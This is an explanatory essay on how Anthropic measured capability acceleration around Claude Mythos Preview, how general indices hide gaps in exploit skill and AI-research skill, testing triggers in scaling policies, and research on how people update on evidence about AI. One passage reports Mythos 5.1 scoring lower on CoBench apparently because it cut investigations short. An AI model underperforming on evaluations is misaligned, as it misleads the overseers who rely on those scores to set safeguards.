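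Anthropic used to test models on a set of research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could hardly automate research. But Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, beat the thresholds for top human performance, so the tasks could no longer rule out that ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model introduced another check, which used the AECI to see whether general capabilities were improving faster than before. If they weren't, AI was presumably not speeding up their improvement, but Anthropic would have to find the cause of any acceleration.

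### How Anthropic measured the bend

Anthropic fitted the AECI to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. It then plotted only the Claude models that had set a new company record, which left a handful of points. It fitted two lines to these points, placing the break at each of the three previous models, and the ratio of their slopes ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on the break.

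The range is wide because so few models come after the break. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, but the only later model is then Mythos Preview, which came out two months after Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later with the same score, the slope after the break would have been about half as steep. The policy's threshold is a doubling of pace, so the measured ratio is below the threshold with the break at Opus 4.5 and above it with the break at Opus 4.6.

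Anthropic tested the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index at each past release date to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. It considered the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, because most were too easy for Mythos Preview and few were left to determine its position at the top of the scale.

The AECI's published error bars may be too narrow. They come from 100 refits, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks, so any two refits use mostly the same benchmarks. A plain average would vary only half as much across these subsets as it would across fresh sets of benchmarks. The AECI is more complicated than an average, but the same problem probably affects it.

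### Four reasons for discounting the bend

Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upward but denied that AI assistance had doubled the pace. It gave four reasons.

Anthropic's most direct reason was that people, not AI, had made the advances behind the gains. It interviewed the researchers involved, who said they had worked without significant help from the models available at the time. The company admits that it can support this reason least in public, because the details are sensitive, though it showed more to outside reviewers. The interviews cover only the gains that Anthropic could identify, and the researchers may not remember how much a coding assistant helped.

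Anthropic also argued that the index is a lagging measure. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that built it, so any AI contribution came from earlier models, and Mythos Preview's own effect on research would show only in its successors. This is true, but it doesn't make the bend less worrying. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*, Ryan Greenblatt points out that if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause a larger one. The lag also means that a straight line up to a new model can't rule out that the model itself will speed up research.

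In an internal survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI assistance. Anthropic argued that research also needs computing power to test ideas, so progress speeds up by less than staff output does. It estimated that research progress had less than doubled in speed, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40 times.

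Greenblatt is sceptical of the 40. In his model, two-thirds of AI progress comes from research and one-third from larger training runs. If staff work *L* times as fast while the computing power for experiments stays fixed, the speed of overall progress becomes

⅔ × Lᵃ + ⅓

where *a* is the weight of labour in research. His best guess for *a* is 0.55, and he considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The answer depends heavily on that choice:

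| Weight of labour, *a* | Progress if staff are 4 times as productive | Productivity needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times as fast | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times as fast | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times as fast | 3.7 times |

The survey's figure would already put Anthropic over its threshold at the highest weight. Reaching Anthropic's 40 would require an *a* of about 0.25, which is below the whole range. Anthropic didn't publish its calculation, so outsiders can't tell whether it used a different model or doesn't take the survey's units literally.

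The survey figure is doubtful. Greenblatt distinguishes several meanings of a fourfold gain, including that the company would do equally well if everyone worked four times as fast without AI. It could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which is a weaker claim because people with an AI assistant take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic's later card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes the survey as an informal opt-in poll with 130 responses. Greenblatt's guess for the first meaning is 1.55 times, which in his model makes progress about 1.2 times as fast. He and Anthropic both conclude that the pace of progress less than doubled, but Anthropic assumes that productivity matters little, while Greenblatt assumes that it rose little. If productivity matters more than Anthropic assumes and rose more than Greenblatt assumes, the company was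 close to its threshold.

Output figures also don't show how much sooner the next model will arrive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, but that figure measures Claude's share of only one activity.

Anthropic reported that early claims of major research contributions by Mythos Preview turned out to be overstated when examined. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, because it followed up mainly on positive claims. Nobody outside the company can check these cases. They also cover only large, visible contributions, though many small ones could speed up research just as much.

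Anthropic based its decision mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer rather than on any of this evidence. After talking to staff and watching their work, the officer judged that the model wasn't close to replacing researchers. Of 18 employees asked, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. The company concluded that the model didn't cross the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

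In May, METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined the corresponding section of Anthropic's February risk report, which predates Mythos Preview, and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied an unpublished document with the survey's questions and some results of its internal monitoring for acceleration, so METR could check part of the case that the public can't.

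Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. This is the best-known decision about the model, and it didn't depend on the index. Anthropic noted that its scaling policy hadn't required the decision either.

### What later models added

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after publishing the Mythos Preview card. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) that the company acknowledged the new model ranked below Mythos Preview. In the Opus 4.7 card, Anthropic fitted a line through the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above that line, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, equal to about five months of progress at the earlier pace.

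thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, takes this as support for the view that Mythos Preview beat the trend because it was larger. Todd mentions that it also cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times the size. This is the best public evidence against an AI-driven speed-up, although it points to computing power at least as much as to the human discoveries that Anthropic described. Opus 4.7 can't show whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research, because Anthropic's staff had been using an early version widely for only seven weeks.

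Outsiders could check the jump only by rescaling Anthropic's own scores, as in the estimate that put Mythos Preview on the public index's trend. Todd reports a complaint that Anthropic assigned the score of 130 to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would make the rescaled score too high. Such an error could change Mythos Preview's position relative to its rivals but not the slope ratio, because shifting or stretching the scale changes both slopes by the same factor.

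More useful evidence came in September from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 on the AECI (interval 158.20 to 169.00), up from 159.46 for Mythos 5, released in June. That gain of 2.5 points in just under three months is a rate of about 11 points a year, close to the old pace. Anthropic now regards the jump at Mythos Preview as a "one-time event" that raised the trend line without making it steeper.

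This result provides some of the evidence that was missing in April. If Mythos Preview had greatly sped up research, models built with its help should have improved faster, and so far they haven't. But the interval for Mythos 5.1 spans almost 11 points, more than the roughly 7 extra points the index would have gained if the pace had doubled for six months. Errors shared by neighbouring models partly cancel when Anthropic compares their scores, so the trend is probably more certain than any single score, but the card doesn't show by how much.

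A steady trend is also consistent with a large contribution from AI. In the same card, Anthropic calls its internal use of AI a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress. If progress would otherwise have slowed because the easier improvements had already been made, AI could be what kept the trend steady. The check assumes that everything else would have continued at the usual pace.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers all its models together, still rated the risk from automated research as low. But the company was less confident than before, partly because it saw early signs of a possible acceleration. It redacted many of the measures behind this judgment from the public version.

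### Similar overall, different at one thing

An index can also mislead in the other direction, by making two models look alike when one of them is far better at something dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July, says that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. On the September AECI, Opus 5 was slightly ahead. Its results on exploiting software flaws were very different:

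| Model | AECI (95% interval) | Working exploits, Firefox test | Top scores, OSS-Fuzz test | Trials that found a flaw, OSS-Fuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 159.5 (156.3 to 165.5) | 88.4% | 13 | 80.0% |
| Opus 5 | 160.7 (157.4 to 167.1) | 52.4% | 4 | 79.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 (158.2 to 169.0) | 98.0% | 17 | 78.7% |

In the Firefox test, a model starts from known crashes in an old version of the browser and tries to produce a working exploit. Opus 5 scored 36 points below the weaker of the two Mythos models, although we would expect it to score between them based on the index alone. The OSS-Fuzz test, which covers 228 open-source projects, shows that the difference is in exploiting flaws. All three models found flaws about equally often, but Opus 5 reached the most serious level of exploit only 4 times, against 13 for Mythos 5.

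The Firefox figures need some caution because each model's 250 trials started from only 50 groups of crashes, and Anthropic found that nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes in the same test used the same two bugs. If that also holds for the newer models, the 36-point gap may largely reflect skill with two bugs. The OSS-Fuzz counts come from more varied software, and a split as uneven as 13 to 4 would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

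The UK's AI Security Institute found Opus 5 and Mythos 5 similar at attacking its simulated company networks, so even an average of cyber tests could have hidden their difference in exploits almost as much as the general index did.

Anthropic used the narrow results to set its cyber safeguards. Fable 5.1's filters block requests more readily than Opus 5's because, according to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 is the newer model and has greater cyber capabilities. The next Opus model, Opus 5.5, was the first in that line to launch with safeguards of a similar class to Fable 5.1's.

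Model 2, an unreleased system that the August report made public (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026), had the same kind of gap in AI research. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* says it was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. thezvi guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't train it in many general skills.

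In that test, called CoBench, a model gets a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages from a past date and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic expects a true substitute for its staff to score at least 85%, so Model 2 still fell well short. But a 12-point gain on CoBench is more relevant to the policy's question than a small rise on an index of hundreds of mostly unrelated tests.

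CoBench also has faults. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 on it, although Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that the model scored lower because it cut its investigations short. METR's tests of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic quotes in the September card, also had mixed results. The model did markedly better than public models at a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR considered this consistent with an above-trend gain in some research skills, but thought that training on similar tasks might also explain it. On work that needed more judgment, the model was still below expert level. METR's overall view was close to Anthropic's, but METR relied mainly on information that Anthropic supplied.

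### Turning index points into hours

After the Mythos Preview card appeared, a forum post converted the jump into a time horizon. It multiplied the highest slope ratio, 4.28, by the two months since Opus 4.6 to get 8.6 months of ordinary progress. With time horizons doubling every three months, that is 2.9 doublings, which would raise Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours to 87 hours, or more than two working weeks.

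METR later put the model's 50% time horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The 87-hour figure lies outside that interval. This doesn't refute it outright, since METR's tasks were too short to measure such a long horizon well. The calculation has a more basic weakness, which is that other equally simple conversions of the same jump give very different answers:

| Method | Doublings | Time horizon |
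|---|---|---|
| Highest slope ratio, 4.28 | 2.9 | 87 hours |
| Lowest slope ratio, 1.86 | 1.2 | 28 hours |
| Jump of about 8 points at the old pace of 15.7 a year | 2.0 | 49 hours |
| Jump of about 8 points, with 5 points to a doubling | 1.6 | 36 hours |

The last row uses Epoch AI's rule of thumb for the public index, which may not fit the AECI. Todd got about 40 hours by using the past relationship between the AECI and METR's results. A slope ratio is a poor starting point for the conversion because it describes the steepness of a fitted line, which need not pass through either model's actual score. The 8-point jump is closer to what Anthropic measured.

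The post then described a scenario in which time horizons kept doubling every month and reached more than five working years by the end of 2026. Its author called this scenario unlikely and thought Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. The September scores support that view. Every method in the table also assumes that the jump raised software skills by as much as it usually would, which is a risky assumption for a model that stood out so much at exploits.

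### What prompts a closer test

Developers can't run every expensive test on every version of a model, so they need a rule for when to test. For several years, they based that rule on a general measure called effective compute, the computing power needed to train an equally good model with older methods. It therefore counts better techniques as well as more hardware. Anthropic's first scaling policy, in 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute rose fourfold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of the same year called for them at every doubling, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold rise. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set a three-month interval for testing improvements made after the main training.

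These triggers assume that dangerous skills grow roughly in step with general ability. They work well if the general component dominates. Their main advantage is that a developer can apply them during training. But a developer could add a lot of specialised cyber training without using much effective compute, so the rule would not require a test.

Later rules rely less on a fixed multiple. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release and starts with automated tests designed for each risk. Google DeepMind moved to "early warning" tests in each domain, with alert levels set below the dangerous level. Neither approach requires a general index to rise before testing begins.

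Anthropic still uses overall capability to decide how much risk assessment a new model needs. Its policy requires a new discussion of risk when a model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last risk report. For models that don't advance the frontier, Anthropic may skip costly studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous biology. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) noted that the model didn't advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview and judged that the risks remained low.

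This saves effort and is reasonable when the new model is clearly weaker in every area, but it is less safe when two models are close. In July, Anthropic considered Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5, but in September it called Opus 5 its "previous frontier". The AECI gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 was 1.3 points, far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, lets a developer skip independent outside testing if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on any of the relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. An average isn't enough, because losses in some domains could mask a gain in another. Compared with Mythos 5, Opus 5 would pass on the exploit tests but not on CoBench, where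 it scored higher.

Noise makes this rule difficult to apply. If two equally capable models are scored on 20 benchmarks with independent errors, the new one will score lower on all 20 about once in a million times. Real benchmark errors are often shared, which makes that outcome more likely, but almost any new model will still score higher on some benchmark by chance. The rule therefore depends on how large a margin counts as negligible. If the margin is too small, developers will have to retest nearly everything, and if it is too large, they will miss a small but real gain in a dangerous skill.

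## How people actually update on benchmark results

When safety staff decide what counts as a negligible margin, they are judging how much a score should change their minds. The signal-extraction formula gives the best answer if they know the variances. Psychologists and economists have found that people systematically deviate from it, although most of their studies used playing cards, inflation figures or single AI answers rather than benchmark averages.

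### Striking evidence and reliable evidence

In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, Griffin and Tversky (1992) distinguished the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) from its weight (how reliable it is). They argued that people become over- or underconfident because they attend too much to strength and too little to weight, as Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues (2001) summarise in *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets*.

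Suppose a new model and an old one seem equally likely to be better, and the better model wins 60% of the tasks on which they differ. Each win for the new model multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each loss divides them by 1.5. A record of 4 wins and no losses gives odds of 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, and so does a record of 22 wins and 18 losses. An evaluator should be 84% sure that the new model is better in both cases, but 4 out of 4 looks decisive and 22 out of 40 looks like a tie. Griffin and Tversky's account predicts that people will be too confident after the first record and not confident enough after the second.

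The forum post that estimated an 87-hour time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview made a similar mistake by relying on the most striking but least reliable of Anthropic's slope ratios.

### Weak signals and strong ones

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) varied the strength of the evidence and told people exactly how strong it was. A computer picked a green or a purple deck with equal probability. Subjects knew how many diamonds and spades each deck held, saw one card, and stated the probability that it came from the green deck. If diamonds make up 60% of the green deck and 40% of the purple one, drawing a diamond means a 60% chance that the deck is green.

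The 500 subjects faced 16 levels of informativeness, with correct answers from 50.5% to 95.3% for the likelier deck. They moved too far on weak evidence and not far enough on strong evidence, and the switch came at about 64%. They treated the weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were. If *S* is the correct change in the log odds, the fitted formula for the change people make is

0.88 × S^0.76

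We can apply this formula to the earlier example, in which an evaluator sees either a surprise of 8 points on one cyber benchmark or a surprise of 2 points on the average of ten benchmarks:

| Evidence and question | Correct probability | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest card: is it the likelier deck? | 50.5% | 51.1% |
| Average up 2: did cyber-specific progress beat its trend? | 51.6% | 52.8% |
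| Average up 2: is the model better at cyber than expected? | 84% | 78% |
| Cyber test up 8: did cyber-specific progress beat its trend? | 88% | 82% |
| Strongest card: is it the likelier deck? | 95.3% | 88.4% |

A reader with this bias would overreact to the average as evidence of cyber-specific progress and underreact to it as evidence of better cyber skills overall. The overreaction is only about one percentage point, so it can't explain why a reader would take a 2-point rise in an index as 2 points of cyber-specific progress. That reader has more likely failed to distinguish cyber-specific progress from overall improvement in cyber skills.

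Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern with a signal-extraction model. People have only a rough sense of how informative a card is, so they pull their estimate towards a typical level. The exponent, 0.76, is a ratio of variances like *w*. It implies that the variance of people's imprecision is about a third of the variance they expect in how informative signals are, with both measured on a log scale. Subjects who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning made smaller errors in both directions, as did subjects with more practice.

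The same study found signs of the bias where people had real money at stake. A well-calibrated forecaster's probability should move only when the forecaster learns something, so total movement should on average match the fall in uncertainty. The study checked this on more than 20,000 sporting events and on options tied to the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved more than uncertainty fell long before the outcome, when a day's news means little, and tended to move too little near the end. However, prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, and time to the outcome is only a stand-in for how informative the news is.

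Subjects also reacted too little to the number of signals, as Griffin and Tversky had found. This matters for benchmarks because evaluators often have many modest results that point the same way. If the errors are independent, ten such results can together be strong evidence even when no single one is impressive.

### Slow averages and jumpy individuals

Economists have tested updating outside the laboratory by comparing forecasters' revisions with their later errors. Suppose forecasters raise their average inflation forecast from 2% to 3%. If they used their information well, the rise should not predict whether 3% will be too high or too low. If inflation usually comes out above 3% after such a rise, the average moved too little. *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2015) found this slow updating in average forecasts.

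Bordalo and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the comparison on individual forecasters and mostly found the opposite. When a forecaster raised a forecast sharply, the new forecast tended to be too high.

Forecasters can each overreact to news while their average forecast underreacts. Suppose each forecaster sees the true value plus a private error, and the best response is to move 40% of the way towards what they see, but everyone moves 50%. If the true value is 10 points above expectations, the average forecast rises by only 5 points, because the private errors cancel out. But a forecaster who saw a value 16 points above expectations raises their forecast by 8 points, when the best response was to raise it by 6.4.

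In general, let *K* be the best fraction to move and *G* the fraction that people actually move. A regression of errors (outcome minus forecast) on revisions gives these slopes:

average forecast: (1 − G) / G

individual forecasts: K / G − 1

With K = 0.4 and G = 0.5, the average slope is 1 and the individual slope is −0.2. If everyone responded perfectly, with G = K = 0.4, the individual slope would be zero, but the average slope would be 1.5. An average that responds slowly therefore doesn't prove that anyone reasons badly.

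This explanation requires each person's information to have its own errors. When everyone reads the same published benchmark score, they share its error, so if they all overreact to an inflated score, the average opinion will overreact too. The average opinion is more likely to update slowly when people follow different benchmarks or notice the same result at different times.

### What a few answers tell people about an AI

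Most users judge an AI system from a handful of answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

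People didn't change their prediction for most randomly chosen pairs of questions. They were more likely to revise it after a wrong answer than after a right one, with estimated chances of 46% and 32% in a statistical model of their responses.

Ignoring a single answer on an unrelated subject is not a serious mistake, because one answer is weak evidence of a model's general level. People made more serious mistakes when they did generalise. For example, after Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which positions players held in a soccer match, people expected it to solve an almost identical problem, but it failed.

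Vafa and colleagues estimated how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight models. GPT-4 matched best for a user who relies on a model whenever they are more than 50% confident in it, and worst for one who demands 99%. They conclude that larger models can make people overconfident when mistakes are serious. But at the 99% level, the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and came from 500 sampled pairs, so I wouldn't put much weight on the ranking.

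Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people judge an AI's mistakes as they would a person's. They gave ChatGPT 414 school mathematics problems. It solved 82% of them, against 67% for the average person, and did about equally well on problems that people find easy and hard. Participants expected it to do worse on the harder ones. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, participants lowered their prediction for ChatGPT by about 3 points, half as much as for a human. They also lost more confidence after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one.

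A second experiment shows how this can lead people to mistake a specific advantage for a general one. People solved 78% of an easy set of problems and 23% of a hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants made 60 practice choices with feedback, then chose a human or the AI for each set. When the AI had a name and a humanlike manner, 34% chose it for both sets. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 15% did. With ten problems in each set, choosing the AI for both would give only about 1.2 fewer correct answers than choosing a human for the easy set and the AI for the hard one.

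A newer experiment weakens the idea that mistakes on easy tasks reduce reliance on AI more than mistakes on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that failed one, three or five of ten diagram tasks, with the failures on either the easiest or the hardest tasks. Participants then bid to use the tool, with a $0.50 reward for a success. Average bids were $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Easy failures did lower participants' general expectations of AI slightly more than hard failures did.

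The number of errors mattered more. Bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five. Someone who took the observed success rates at face value would have cut their bid by $0.20. But ten tasks provide little evidence, and success also depended on the participant's own instructions to the tool, so a smaller cut may have been sensible.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how people's beliefs about an AI assistant carry over from one task to another. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. Within a task, participants revised their beliefs at about half the rate that Bayes' rule implies. Participants who ended one task with 10 points more confidence in the assistant started the next with 3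 to 4 points more.

Benchmark scores correlate strongly across domains, so some carry-over makes sense for a real model, and 3 or 4 points in 10 may even be too little. Biswas and colleagues treat this carry-over as an error because a rational user would start afresh with each task, but that holds only if performance in one domain doesn't help predict performance in another. It would be an error to keep the same expectation after seeing evidence against it. An earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found that people still expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated after seeing that they aren't.

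The researchers planted the errors in both 2026 experiments, so neither tested a current model. Dreyfuss and Raux used ChatGPT 3.5 from August 2023. The results show how people react to a given pattern of mistakes, but not whether today's models produce patterns that mislead people as badly.

### Forecasters and the pace of progress

*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a late-2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median AI expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on an earlier set of the problems. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

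A reader commented below the institute's post that the set had only 15 problems. The previous best models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that can solve 14% of all such problems would solve at least five of 15 about one time in twenty. The chance of such a lucky result is higher when several developers are trying.

Even if luck played no part, experts could have misjudged this benchmark while being right about the general trend. On the S-shaped curve behind the ECI, a year of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured raises a score from 1 in 15 (about 7%) to 14% if the benchmark's slope is 1.5, and to 33% if it is 3.5. Nobody could have worked out the slope from a few scores near the bottom of the curve. GPT-5.2 also needed less than a year, so the slope would have to be even steeper unless luck or a coding-specific gain helped.

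The 2030 forecast looks more like a misjudgement of the general trend. Whatever the slope, going from 14% to 33% in four years implies progress about a third as fast as going from about 7% to 14% in one. Either the experts expected a sharp slowdown or they didn't think through what their two numbers implied together, though the medians for different years may also come from different people.

Time horizons give a cleaner comparison because the trend was already public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey that began on 20 April 2026, when the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, above the public's forecast and just short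 of the other two.

The experts' figure implies that the time horizon doubles about every seven months. If it doubled every 4.2 months, as AISI estimated from METR's data, it would reach about six hours by the end of the year. METR's later results suggest that the faster pace was more accurate. If the reported horizon of a working week is a 50% time horizon, and the 80% horizon is still about a fifth as long, as it was for Mythos Preview, the best models now have an 80% horizon near 8 hours. The median expert had expected models to reach that level by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. METR changed its tasks in between, so this is only a rough check.

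### Underreaction or the wrong benchmark?

Half of all results should exceed the median forecast, so a result above it isn't in itself a forecasting failure. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. A quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by 2030, so GPT-5.2's score would hardly have surprised them.

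The direction of many misses is more revealing than any single miss, because forecasters who were only misjudging individual benchmarks should be too high on some and too low on others. The institute's earlier work found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on MMLU, MATH (mathematics) and QuALITY (reading). Together with the newer results, this suggests that forecasters underreact to the general trend. Scores on different benchmarks rise together, however, so the five misses are weaker evidence than five independent ones would be.

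The institute could separate the explanations by asking the same people to forecast a general index and a dozen benchmarks. Once the results were in, it could replace each person's index forecast with the actual value and recalculate their benchmark forecasts. If most of the errors disappeared, the forecasters had misjudged the general trend rather than the benchmarks.

Repeated forecasts also help show whether people update enough. The institute asked panelists twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Among those who answered both times, the average rose by 0.20 levels for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. Nobody will know until 2040 whether they moved far enough. But a good forecaster's revisions shouldn't be predictable in advance, so a long run of upward revisions would suggest that the panel keeps moving too little.

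### What nobody seems to have measured

No published study appears to examine how evaluators update on aggregate scores. In the closest work, a pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate given various hypothetical evaluation results (METR, 2025). People may react differently to real results, and 18 participants are too few to estimate how much weight evaluators usually give a result.

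Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by giving evaluators a record of past releases, then showing them a new model whose ten-benchmark average is 2 points above trend. They would ask how much better than expected the model is at cyber, and how much of that is specific to cyber. With the variances used earlier, the right answers are 1.94 and 0.08 points. Someone who answered 2 to both would be confusing general with specific progress, while someone who answered 1 and 0.04 would understand the difference but underreact. Researchers could also show half of the evaluators the separate cyber score to see whether a published breakdown corrects either mistake.
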